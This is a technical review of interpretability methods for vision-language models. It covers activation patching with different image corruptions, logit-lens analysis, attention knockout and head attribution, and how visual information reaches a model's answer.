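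To find the common directions, they collect vectors for the words of many captions, compute their mean $m$, and use principal component analysis to find the directions $k_1, k_2,\dots$ along which the vectors vary most. The leading directions were nearly the same for different sets of captions. They then subtract the first few from each visual token $v$:

$$v' = v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big((v-m)\cdot k_i\big)\,k_i$$

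If a token differs from the mean by 5 along $k_1$ and by 1 along an unrelated "bench" direction, the subtraction removes the 5 and leaves the 1.

After this step, the logit lens in layers 26 to 28 gave "doorway" instead of "a", "refrigerator" instead of "by", and "water" instead of "and". The published examples cover eleven patches in four photographs, too few to show how common the effect is. The original words could also be next-word guesses rather than a result of over-alignment, since "a" and "by" are ordinary next words in a caption and the "couch" example suggests that late visual tokens can contain such guesses. Removing the directions that favour common words would make rarer words appear under either explanation.

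Saini and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to detect objects from the visual tokens, and these did better at every layer after the subtraction. Subtracting a direction can't add information to a vector, though it can make the remaining information easier for a classifier to use. The result fits the claim that the common directions hide visual detail, but doesn't show that they made that detail harder for the VLM itself to use.

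The effect on captions is better evidence that the directions matter to the model. No retraining was involved in these results:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned objects that are not in the image | 15.80% → 12.99% | 10.40% → 8.20% |
| Captions with at least one such object | 52.80% → 45.60% | 35.24% → 29.80% |
| Real objects that the caption mentions | 77.90% → 75.11% | 67.10% → 67.48% |

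LLaVA also mentioned fewer of the real objects, so part of its improvement may come from naming fewer objects overall. Qwen mentioned slightly more of them, so this can't explain its improvement. Fine-tuning the projector with two directions removed also helped. Qwen's captions for satellite and aerial images then scored 74.70 with a language-model judge, compared with 72.30 after ordinary fine-tuning.

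The subtraction changes what the VLM writes, so it intervenes on the model as well as helping researchers read it. A researcher could separate these two roles by letting the VLM run normally, subtracting the directions only from saved copies of its visual tokens, and decoding those copies. If the decoded word still changed from "by" to "refrigerator", then "refrigerator" would have been present in the unaltered model, hidden from the logit lens by a direction that has little to do with the picture.

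## How should an image be corrupted for activation patching?

Activation patching needs a second input on which the model gives a different answer. In "The dog near the trees", a researcher can replace "dog" with "dogs" without changing any other word. A photograph has no equivalent edit, because a single pixel means little by itself and no natural replacement for a patch of brown fur would turn the dog into a cat.

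The choice of corrupted image matters because it sets the zero point of the measurement. Suppose a VLM has to decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the score is the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". The score is +4 on a clean photograph of a cat and −2 on the corrupted image. After the researcher copies one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, it rises to +1:

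$$\text{recovery}=\frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=\frac{1+2}{4+2}=0.5$$

The recovery is 0.5 whether the corrupted image is a photograph of a dog or random noise, but its meaning differs. With the photograph, the activation has outweighed real evidence for "dog". If the image is noise, the −2 reflects only which word the model scores higher without evidence from the image, and the activation has supplied that evidence.

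### Logits or probabilities

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares several ways of scoring a patch and recommends the logit difference over probability. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only likely answers, and the logit difference is −2 in the corrupted run, +1 in the patched run and +4 in the clean run. The corresponding probabilities of "cat" are 0.12, 0.73 and 0.98. The patch therefore recovers 0.5 of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs when measured by logit difference, but 0.71 when measured by probability.

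Measuring recovery in probability can also make it harder to detect components that reduce support for the correct answer. If another patch lowers the score from −2 to −4, its recovery is −0.33 in logits but only −0.12 in probability, because the probability starts at 0.12 and cannot fall below zero.

Another problem arises when the model answers with a word the researcher didn't expect. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B whether a coloured shape was at the top, bottom, left or right of an image. In one patching test, the model ranked the correct position above the other three every time, yet the recovery in probability was only 0.08 because the model had put most of its probability on other words, such as "center". The team also limits recovery to between 0 and 1, so its scores can't show that a patch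 made an answer worse.

### Noise on every image embedding

Corrupting an image with noise means a researcher doesn't have to find an alternative image. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) used noise to adapt activation patching to BLIP, an early VLM with an image encoder, a question encoder that draws on the image through cross-attention, and an answer decoder. Palit and colleagues chose questions about colour, such as "What is the color of the animal?", because BLIP answered 80.23% of them correctly. It scored only 3.27% on counting questions, mainly because it wrote digits where the dataset expected words.

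Their procedure has three steps:

1. Encode the photograph as 577 embeddings, run the rest of the model, and save the state of every token at every layer.
2. Multiply the embeddings by random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation $\nu$, then run the model again.
3. Copy one saved state into the noisy run and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns.

The researcher has to choose the noise level $\nu$. With too little noise, the two runs are almost the same and every patch seems to work, but with too much, no single patch can restore the answer. The team tried values from 0.1 to 30 on 200 questions and chose 5. Average recovery mostly fell as the noise grew, but not steadily, and it was negative at a few levels, which they did not explain. They drew the noise only once per image. If that draw was a single number, the corruption rescaled or reversed all the embeddings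 together, which is a much milder change than separate noise in every coordinate.

Restoring a state had a large effect only in the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and in the last three layers of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP may process the image and the question separately until the end, or that the last layers may override earlier ones that also matter a little. The experiment's design makes overriding quite likely, because the image embeddings stay noisy throughout the patched run. Every cross-attention layer after a restored early state adds noisy information to it again.

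### Noise and swaps in language models

Zhang and Nanda tested whether noise and swaps lead to the same conclusions in language models, where both are easy to apply. They added noise to the embeddings of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. In a separate test, they swapped the key words for related ones of the same token length, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in".

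On 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL around layer 16. With swaps, the peak was two to five times lower, depending on the settings, and hardly visible. The two corruptions also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small when the task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with the right name.

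Head 10 in the first layer suggests a possible cause. On normal text, it helps the model by detecting that a name has occurred before, but under noise it seemed to do harm. Zhang and Nanda plotted its attention and found that the usual pattern had largely disappeared, probably because a first-layer head receives the noisy embeddings directly. The noise had apparently broken the mechanism that the experiment was meant to measure.

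They call this evidence tentative and say they aren't claiming that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave the sharper peak. But they recommend swaps because a sentence about the Colosseum is an ordinary input, unlike a noisy embedding.

### Pairs of real photographs

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, looked for a visual equivalent of the word swap. Their method, NOTICE, uses pairs of real photographs that differ in one labelled property. They took the pairs from three existing datasets:

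- SVO-Probes labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, so a puppy lying on grass can be paired with a goat lying on grass.
- MIT-States labels objects with their condition, such as a modern or an ancient building.
- A set of small black-and-white portraits labels faces with one of seven emotions.

The model then chooses between two answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" For each dataset, the team used 500 questions that BLIP had answered correctly, with the right answer listed first in half of them. BLIP's accuracy on SVO-Probes was only 16.1%, partly because the scoring required an exact match, so the findings for that dataset cover a small and possibly unusual share of its questions.

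NOTICE patches activations at word positions rather than at image-patch positions. In the puppy and goat example, the researcher copies the activations at the word "puppy" from one run to the other. The question is the same in both runs, so every word has an exact counterpart even though the two photographs' patches don't correspond.

In BLIP, patching with pairs of photographs gave large effects for MLPs in the middle layers, while patching with noise gave a large effect only for the last MLP. Results from photograph pairs also resembled those from swapping words in the question. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because other studies had found middle layers important and partly because, they say, Zhang and Nanda showed that noise can produce illusory results.

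This overstates what Zhang and Nanda found. Also, in GPT-2 XL, noise produced the strong peak in the early-to-middle layers and swaps flattened it, so we can't judge a corruption by whether it finds important middle layers. A better argument for the pairs is that a photograph of a goat is an ordinary input, so the model should process it normally.

The images in each pair still differ in more than their labels. The goat may be larger than the puppy, and the grass may be a different colour. Golovanevsky and colleagues think this does little harm because image encoders recognise objects against many backgrounds, and they cite Vilas and colleagues for support. But Vilas and colleagues also found that many background patches still identified the class after the object had gone. Patching an activation that restores the answer "puppy" might therefore be restoring information about the background.

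To control the background, the team also repainted parts of photographs with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In one example, a man sitting on sand became a man sitting on a chair. The patching results closely resembled those from SVO-Probes, which suggests that background differences had not caused the main pattern. Some repainted images had faults such as extra fingers.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then patched single heads, looking for ones with large effects in all three datasets. In BLIP they found three:

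- Head 0 of layer 3 links a noun to the patches that show the object, and an emotion to the region around the mouth.
- Head 3 of layer 5 mostly attends away from the object.
- Head 11 of layer 0 reduces attention to patches with extreme scores. It mattered when the team corrupted the question, but not when they corrupted the image.

In LLaVA-1.5, all the heads that mattered for both images and text seemed to work like the last of these. The team concluded that BLIP's cross-attention heads connect words with image regions and that LLaVA's self-attention heads don't. Patching shows that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of their roles come from attention maps, which don't show what information a head moves, so the contrast between the two models is less certain.

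### When the corruption changes the conclusion

Salazar and colleagues used both kinds of corruption on the same VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, and the same task. They asked the model to name an object and tested whether the states at the question's words carried the answer.

In the first version, the two runs used images of different objects. The team copied the states of the question's words, but not those of the image tokens, from one run to the other at every layer. The model still named the object in the receiving run's image every time with synthetic shapes, and in 96.7% of 61 pairs with photographs. In the second version, the team replaced the image with uniform noise and copied in the states of the same words from a run on the original image. The model named the right shape every time, and the right object in 81.9% of photographs.

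Together, the noise test and the swap suggest that the question's words contain information about the object, but that the model relies on the image tokens when it has them. A researcher who ran only the noise test could conclude that the model gets the answer from the words, and one who ran only the swap could conclude that the words contain nothing about the object. Noise removes one source of information and tests whether the other is enough, while a swap makes the two sources compete.

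### Editing one part of a photograph

Editing a photograph in place can keep the background that a pair of separate photographs would change. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, used yes/no questions from GQA, a large set of questions about photographs with annotated objects. To corrupt the image for "Is the object red?", they follow these steps:

1. GPT-4o suggests a substitute for one part of the question, such as "green" for "red".
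2. A segmentation model, SAM, outlines the object.
3. An image editor, PowerPaint, repaints that region.
4. A person checks the result and rejects failed edits and edits that changed something else, about 10% of the total.
5. The team keeps the pair only if the model answers correctly on the original and incorrectly on the edited image.

The final set had 12,647 questions about attributes (material and colour), objects (animals, vehicles and indoor items) and relations (positions and actions). Wang and colleagues patched LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on this set.

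Object information had its main effect in earlier layers than attribute and relation information did. At the last position before the answer, the most influential attention block in LLaVA was in layer 16 and the most influential MLP was in layer 18. In InstructBLIP, they were in layers 13 and 23. Under the logit lens, the outputs of these attention blocks decoded to clues such as "ski" or "woman", and the MLP outputs decoded to "yes" or "no". These results are consistent with attention retrieving the relevant detail and the MLPs turning it into an answer, though few examples have been published.

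Step 5 makes sure there is an effect to restore, but it also selects the edits that the model reacts to most. For a yes/no question such as "Is the car red?", the correct answer becomes "no" if PowerPaint turns a red car green, but the model may also answer "no" if PowerPaint turns the car into an unrecognisable smear. Only the manual check separates the successful edit from the failed one.

Wang and colleagues also score patches less carefully than they edit images. They measure the change in the correct answer's logit without subtracting the other answer's logit. A patch that raised the logits of "yes" and "no" by 2 each would score 2, even though it wouldn't bring the model any closer to answering "yes".

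They identified important heads in a different way, by replacing each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. This gave them a list of helpful heads and a list of harmful ones for each type of question. Removing these heads, or strengthening the helpful ones and weakening the harmful ones, changed accuracy as follows:

| Average accuracy on the GQA questions | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
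|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 84.72% | 87.04% |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.57% | 87.29% |
| Ten most helpful heads removed | 82.34% | 82.26% |
| Ten most harmful heads removed | 88.51% | 90.85% |
| Helpful heads strengthened, harmful heads weakened | 89.48% | 91.65% |

The team chose the heads and measured the gains on the same questions, which probably inflates the gains. On POPE, a separate set of questions about whether an object is present, the same changes raised LLaVA's accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. Some of the effect carries over to new questions, but much less than the table suggests.

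### One image, two prompts

A researcher can also keep the image the same and change the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches between two prompts about the same altered picture, one asking for the colour shown and the other for the object's usual colour. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) changes a single word in the prompt, which turns a safe request about an image into an unsafe one.

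Pairs that keep the same image and change only the prompt are as well controlled as "dog" and "dogs", but they can't show where the model stores the image's content. In a VLM that places the image before the prompt and uses causal attention, the activations at the visual tokens are identical in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. These pairs can still show how the model uses an image under different instructions.

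*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* also varies the strength of the patch. It mixes the two activations instead of replacing one with the other:

$$\tilde a=(1-\epsilon)\,a_{\text{corrupted}}+\epsilon\,a_{\text{clean}}$$

with $\epsilon$ set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A steady change in the answer would suggest that the activation acts in proportion to its size, while a sudden jump would suggest a threshold. A half-and-half mixture may itself be a state that the model never produces, however, so the results for full replacement are easier to interpret.

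### Do the positions match?

A patching experiment copies the state at position 100 in one run to position 100 in the other. In a sentence with one word swapped, both positions hold the same word or its replacement. With images, this depends on the corruption:

| Corrupted input | Does a patch position show the same thing in both runs? |
|---|---|
| The same image with noise | Yes |
| A different photograph | Usually not |
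| The same photograph with a local edit | Yes, outside the edited region |
| The mirror image | Only after reversing the columns |
| The same image with a different prompt | Yes |

If the puppy is on the left of one photograph and the goat is on the right of the other, copying the activations at the puppy's patches into the goat photograph's run replaces activations for the lawn and leaves the goat's in place. The model then has evidence for both animals, so low recovery wouldn't mean that the puppy's patches were unimportant.

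NOTICE avoids the problem by patching words, and Salazar and colleagues avoid it by patching all the image tokens as a group. Patching them together lets Salazar and colleagues pair a photograph with its mirror image for questions about left and right, which is about the closest image equivalent of a one-word swap. But patching the whole image can't show which part of it matters.

Copying too many activations makes the result trivial. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching the full sequence of activations from a run on a photograph with normal colours into a run on a recoloured version changes a VLM's answer to the normal colour. The paper patches the full sequence because visual information is spread over hundreds of tokens. But if the prompt is the same and the patch replaces the state at every position, the later layers receive exactly what they would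 have received from the normal photograph, so the answer has to change whichever layer the researcher picks.

A local edit keeps most token positions aligned between the original and edited images, but the image encoder mixes information across patches before the language model receives them. Repainting a car green therefore also changes the tokens around it, so restoring only the tokens inside the car's outline may leave some information about the green car in the surrounding tokens.

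The number of tokens can also differ, because some newer VLMs, including Qwen2-VL, produce more visual tokens for larger images. With 14-pixel patches and one token per patch, a 336-by-336-pixel image gives 24 rows of 24 tokens, while an image 448 pixels wide and 336 high gives 24 rows of 32. Position 300 is then in row 13 of the first image and row 10 of the second, and the last 192 tokens of the wider image have no counterpart. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) avoided the same problem in text by excluding every corruption that changed the number of tokens. With images, the researcher can usually resize both to the same dimensions first.

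### One patch or a region?

Even with perfect alignment, patching one image token at a time can miss an important object because neighbouring patches often contain similar information. Suppose the cat in the worked example covers 20 patches, and the model's answer depends on their average. In the corrupted image, they show a dog. Restoring one of them raises the score from −2 to −1.7, a recovery of 0.05 that is easy to overlook. Restoring all 20 raises it to +4.

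Noise can have the opposite effect. When the other 19 patches no longer show a dog, one clear view of a cat's ear may be enough for the model to answer "cat". Each of the 20 patches could then have a high recovery alone, and the recoveries would add up to far more than 1. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, saw this kind of overlap between attention and MLP blocks after adding noise to all the visual tokens. Restoring a group of blocks together had, on average, about a third of the summed effect of restoring each block separately.

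Region size also mattered in Neo and colleagues' ablations on LLaVA-1.5, which damaged descriptions about twice as much when they included the tokens next to the object. A sensible experiment therefore patches regions of several sizes and compares each with a random region of the same size.

Zhang and Nanda found that restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at once in language models gave a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of single layers. Salazar and colleagues saw no difference in a similar test on their VLM.

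### Where to patch

The model's architecture also limits where researchers can intervene. In LLaVA, they can patch the state at an image position in any layer. A VLM with cross-attention, such as BLIP or Flamingo, has no image positions in its language model, so they have to patch either the image embeddings before the text attends to them or the output of a cross-attention head at a word. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) traces failures to combine text and image to mid-to-late cross-attention layers in generative models, but to pooled or projection components in contrastive encoders, which include CLIP. A peak at layer 15 may therefore reflect different kinds of operation in two models.

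The position also matters within one model, and patching at the wrong one can make important attention heads look unimportant. In LLaVA, Golovanevsky and colleagues first patched heads at the correct answer's word in the question, as they had in BLIP, and the largest average change in logit difference was 0.016. When they patched at the marker just before the model's reply instead, the average change reached 0.4 for some heads.

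### The cat-dog switch

An image encoder with a class token is the simplest case. The class token has the same position and role for every image, so the researcher doesn't need to match the contents of two photographs patch by patch.

In a Prisma demonstration, the encoder classifies one photograph as a tabby cat. Replacing the class token's activation in head 4 of layer 11 changes the prediction to Border Collie. This activation is the head's weighted average of value vectors, before the output matrix is applied. According to the attention pattern, the head collects information from the patches showing the cat's ears and face.

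This shows that the head's output can decide between the two classes in that image, but not that the head distinguishes cats from dogs in general. Whether a prediction flips depends on how close it was to begin with. A head that shifts the difference by 0.6 points will flip the answer if "tabby" leads by 0.5, while a head that shifts it by 3 points, five times as much, won't if "tabby" leads by 5.

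One example also can't show how often patching this head flips the prediction, or whether patching other heads would do the same. To find out, a researcher would need to patch every head on many cat-dog pairs, average the recovery for each head, and use pairs of other animals as a control. If patching head 4 also changed the model's prediction from goldfinch to robin, it would be wrong to call the head a "cat-dog switch".

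### When the output is a movement

Every score so far has compared words, captions or classes. A vision-language-action model has no logit for a correct answer, because it takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Wulff and Cangelosi patched two such models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and used the error in the predicted movement as the score (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026).

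Both models generate movements by flow matching. During training, the developers mix a recorded movement $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$, and the model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, $x_1-x_0$. Wulff and Cangelosi measure how far the prediction is from that direction:

$$\mathcal M=\left\|v_\theta(x_t,t,o)-(x_1-x_0)\right\|^2$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the predicted direction, $x_t$ is the mixture at stage $t$, and $o$ is the encoded instruction and camera images. In one dimension, if the recorded movement is 1.0 and the noise is 0.2, the correct direction is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. If a corrupted instruction makes the model predict 0.2 and a patch raises this to 0.6, the squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.04.

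Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instruction and left the images alone. They used 10,000 moments from recordings of a simulated robot performing ten tasks, and five kinds of corruption:

- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- the opposite direction, such as "right" for "left"
- an object that is not in the scene
- no instruction at all

Patching every component separately is slow. A single LLaVA experiment in NOTICE took at least 90 hours on one graphics card. The team therefore relied mainly on attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient of the score:

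$$\text{estimated effect}=(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_a\mathcal M$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It assumes that the score changes linearly as an activation moves from its value on one image to its value on the other.

By this estimate, reversing a direction had the largest effects in both models, mostly in the early layers. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym, even though the object's absence made the task impossible.

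To check the attribution patching estimates, Wulff and Cangelosi ran ordinary activation patching on some of the layers. In GR00T the two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089, which is not distinguishable from zero. For reversed directions in $\pi_{0.5}$, attribution patching predicted a positive effect where activation patching measured a negative one. The estimated ranking of layers is therefore credible for GR00T but not for $\pi_{0.5}$.

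In both models, the sizes of the effects are easier to interpret than their signs. The score measures error, so a patch that brings the prediction closer to the recording should have a negative effect. Yet Wulff and Cangelosi treat the negative effects in late layers as the surprising ones and suggest that later components may be repairing the damage.

The recordings also limit what the score can measure. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the robot correctly goes right, the error rises because the robot went left in the recording. As Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge, a large effect therefore shows that the instruction influences the movement, but not that the model understands it. They leave corrupted images to future work, which would face the same problem. Moving a mug to the other side of the camera image would make the recorded movement wrong, so the researcher would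 need a new recording of the altered scene.

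## By what path does image information reach the answer?

A VLM predicts the first word of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. If the question is "What is on the bed?" and the picture shows a cat, information about the cat starts in the visual tokens, and only attention can move it to the last position. The last position may attend directly to the cat's patches, or to the word "bed" after that word has attended to the picture, or both.

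### Attention knockout

Attention knockout separates these routes by blocking one of them. At chosen layers, the researcher adds −∞ to the attention scores between chosen positions before the softmax, which sets their attention weights to zero. The remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one, which means a knockout strengthens some connections as well as removing others. For example, if the last position places 0.5 of its weight on the cat's patches, 0.3 on the question and 0.2 on itself, blocking the patches raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4.

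Unlike ablating the cat's tokens, a knockout leaves the information in place, so other positions can still read it and pass it on. Researchers usually block attention in about ten consecutive layers at once, because otherwise the last position could read the information one layer later.

### Two accounts from 2024

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied factual questions such as "Name a movie directed by this director", where LLaVA has to recognise a person and then recall a fact. Without blocking anything, they computed the vector that the attention heads move from each visual token to the last word of "this director", after applying the value and output matrices. The largest contributions came in the first attention layer, from the last of the 576 visual tokens (540 to 576). In layers 16 and 17,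 information then moved from "director" to the last position. The team suggested that the late visual tokens summarise the image information relevant to the question.

They also used patching, replacing a phrase such as "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the question no longer depended on the picture, then restoring activations layer by layer. Restoring the MLPs in the first four layers had the largest effect. When the same kind of language model answered in text alone, the largest effect came from layers 4 to 7. Editing one early MLP raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on questions that LLaVA had got wrong. This shows that editing early layers can change the answer, but not that the missing fact would normally be stored there.

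Neo and colleagues used knockout on LLaVA-1.5 with their 100 handwritten questions about objects. The table gives the share of the original performance that remained:

| Blocked connection | Layers 1–10 | Layers 15–24 | Layers 21–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's tokens to last position | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens to last position | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
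| All other visual tokens to last position | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Visual tokens to the last row of visual tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They concluded that LLaVA extracts object information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers and doesn't need a summary in the last row. The second row of the table supports a direct route, but the model keeps two thirds of its performance when that route is blocked in every layer, so some of the information must be able to reach the answer another way.

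The result for the last row is weaker evidence against Basu and colleagues than a score of 1.00 suggests. LLaVA-1.5 has 24 tokens per row, so about a third of the late tokens they identified lie in the row above and were not blocked. More importantly, if the late tokens already contain a summary when they pass from the projector to the first attention layer, the image encoder must have made it, and blocking attention inside the language model can't prevent this.

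Basu and colleagues' interpretation is also doubtful, because LLaVA's visual tokens can't depend on the question and so can't select what is relevant to it. The 36 tokens may make large contributions simply because they are nearest to the text. Replacing them with averages, or blocking the question's words from attending to them, would test the interpretation more directly.

### Does the task explain the conflict?

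The difference in task explains part of the disagreement between the two teams. It matters a great deal to whether information goes through the question's words, but it doesn't settle their disagreement about whether the last visual tokens hold a summary.

Salazar and colleagues tested this second point on Qwen3-VL-4B by extending their swap of the question's states between two images from object naming to two spatial tasks. The table shows how often the model followed the swapped words instead of the image:

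| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The model therefore names objects by the direct route and judges spatial relations through the question's words. Patching one layer at a time supports this account. For spatial relations, the visual tokens determine the answer in early layers, and the question's words determine it in the middle layers. For an object's position in the image, the route depends on the pictures. The team suspects this is because photographs contain other objects, so the model first has to connect the question to the right one.

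The wording of the prompt can change the path image information takes. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, the question's words also carried object names, although accuracy stayed about the same. The main findings also held in LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and larger Qwen models.

Neo and colleagues asked for an object's name without listing options, the kind of question for which Salazar and colleagues found the direct route. Basu and colleagues' questions also require the model to recall a fact. It is reasonable to expect the model to gather the person's identity at the phrase "this director" before it recalls a film, but the 2026 experiments did not include such questions.

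The methods also contribute to the disagreement. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports knockout evidence that visual information enters the text in the lower-to-middle layers, first broadly and then in a more targeted way. Salazar and colleagues warn that a knockout, like the noise in their object-naming test, can make a model switch to the route through the text and still perform the task. The 0.67 in Neo and colleagues' test may therefore understate how much LLaVA normally depends on direct extraction.

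### Head attribution

A similar problem arises when researchers look for the attention heads that move the image information. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked VLMs to name the main object in a photograph and blocked attention to the image in one head at a time. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's score. Taken at face value, this would mean that hardly any head matters.

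The team's alternative, head attribution, removes many heads together:

1. Choose 75% of the heads at random, which is 768 of the 1,024 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In these heads, replace the image's keys and values with averages over 100 photographs.
2. Record the correct answer's score, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with the image removed from every head scores 0.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times for the same photograph.
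4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the list of intact heads.

$$\hat\pi(x)=b+\sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it isn't, and the weight $\theta_n$ is the head's estimated contribution. On held-out trials, predicted and actual scores had an average correlation above 0.88 in each of the ten VLMs.

Suppose heads A and B both carry the information "dog", either is enough for a full score, and no other head matters. Removing just one of them doesn't change the score. In the random trials, the score is always 1 when A is intact. When A is missing, the average is 0.25, because B is intact in a quarter of the trials. A therefore gets a weight of 0.75, and so does B.

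The two weights add up to 1.5, more than the whole score. A linear model can't represent that the second copy adds nothing once the first is present. The weights describe how much a head matters when three quarters of the others are missing, so they aren't shares of the intact model's answer.

Kim and colleagues tested the ranking by switching heads back on from the highest weight down. This recovered 80% of the score with fewer heads than ranking them by attention to the image or by the effect of removing each one alone. They had to remove many more heads to bring the score below 20% than they had to switch on to reach 80%, and the difference was larger in bigger models. Duplicate information across many heads would explain this.

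Attention weights did not correlate significantly with the heads' contributions, so they were a poor guide to which heads matter. In LLaVA models, early heads attend heavily to the image but contribute little. The important heads are mostly in the middle to late layers. Some matter for nearly every photograph and others only for certain objects. Objects with related meanings tend to depend on similar heads. Rewording the prompt or switching between photographs, sketches and clip art changed the pattern little.

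The team then found that the information went to the marker that opens the model's reply, including the colon at the last position, and almost none went to the words of the question. When only three tokens of this marker could receive image information in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the score was 97.7% of that of a model reduced to its most important heads. This agrees with the direct route for naming objects if "direct" includes the positions just before the answer. It probably also explains some of the performance that survived Neo and colleagues' knockout, since they blocked only the last position.

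In LLaVA, the same method showed that only some of an object's visual tokens contributed, along with a few from the background. Attention was a better guide here, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, but many tokens with high attention weights were still unnecessary. The method needs a lot of compute, about 0.81 GPU-hours per photograph for that model, and Kim and colleagues applied it only to naming objects.

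### How late can restored image tokens repair an answer?

Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, measured when the visual tokens stop affecting the answer. They blurred, darkened or added noise to photographs and kept the cases where this made a correct answer wrong. Then they patched all the visual tokens from the clean run into the damaged run at one layer. If later positions have already collected the wrong information, the patch comes too late to correct the answer.

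The repair limit is the layer at which restoration fixes fewer than half as many answers as it does at the language model's input. The team also tried restoring everything after the image instead (the question, the answer options and the last position). The table gives the layer at which this text restoration starts to fix half of the answers on multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark. The decimals come from interpolating between layers.

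| Model | Layers in the language model | Text restoration begins to work | Image restoration stops working | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.71 | 10.03 | 1.32 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.57 | 10.56 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.57 | 12.95 | 3.38 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.33 | 14.09 | 1.76 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.13 | 15.60 | 2.47 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.10 | 17.38 | 3.29 |
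| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.04 | 26.39 | 4.36 |

It might seem that a third experiment, inserting damaged visual tokens into the clean run, would provide an independent check. It doesn't. Let $P$ be the prompt before the image, $I$ the visual tokens and $T$ everything after them, with subscripts for clean and damaged values. $P$ is the same in both runs because it can't depend on the image. Damaging the visual tokens in the clean run changes

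$$[P, I_{\text{clean}}, T_{\text{clean}}]\rightarrow[P, I_{\text{damaged}}, T_{\text{clean}}]$$

and restoring the text in the damaged run changes

$$[P, I_{\text{damaged}}, T_{\text{damaged}}]\rightarrow[P, I_{\text{damaged}}, T_{\text{clean}}]$$

The later layers receive the same vectors in both cases, so they must give the same answer. Finding that the visual tokens are no longer necessary is therefore the same result as finding that the text tokens are now sufficient.

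In the gap between the two layers (last column), restoring either the image or the text repairs at least half of the answers, so some of the information must be available in both places. For example, if restoring the image repairs 70% of the answers at some layer and restoring the text repairs 60%, at least 30% can be repaired either way. The gap spans little more than one of LLaVA's 32 layers and about four of Gemma's 48. Both copies may exist for longer than this, because the gap covers only the layers where each copy can still determine the answer.

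Knockout gave a similar figure for LLaVA. Bhutani and colleagues blocked all text positions from attending to the image from a given layer onward, and half of the image-dependent answers survived when that layer was 10.09. In Gemma, the knockout layer was about four layers before the repair limit on MMBench but nearly coincided with it on GQA, and the uncertainty was too large for a firm conclusion.

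Bhutani and colleagues' limit near layer 10 is surprisingly early compared with Neo and colleagues' results, in which layers 15 to 24 had the largest effect. The questions could explain the difference, because MMBench lists possible answers, and listing them shifted information into the words in Salazar and colleagues' experiments. Bhutani and colleagues also counted the last position as text, so their limit shows when information leaves the visual tokens but not which later positions receive it first.

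Blur, noise and low light gave repair limits within 1.44 layers of each other on MMBench. The limit can also be estimated from clean photographs alone. The team replaced the visual tokens with those of a plain grey image and found the layer after which this replacement left half of the image-dependent answers intact. They then used that layer to predict the repair limit of a model left out of the fitting. The average error was 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 when they assumed that every model's limit lies at the same relative depth.

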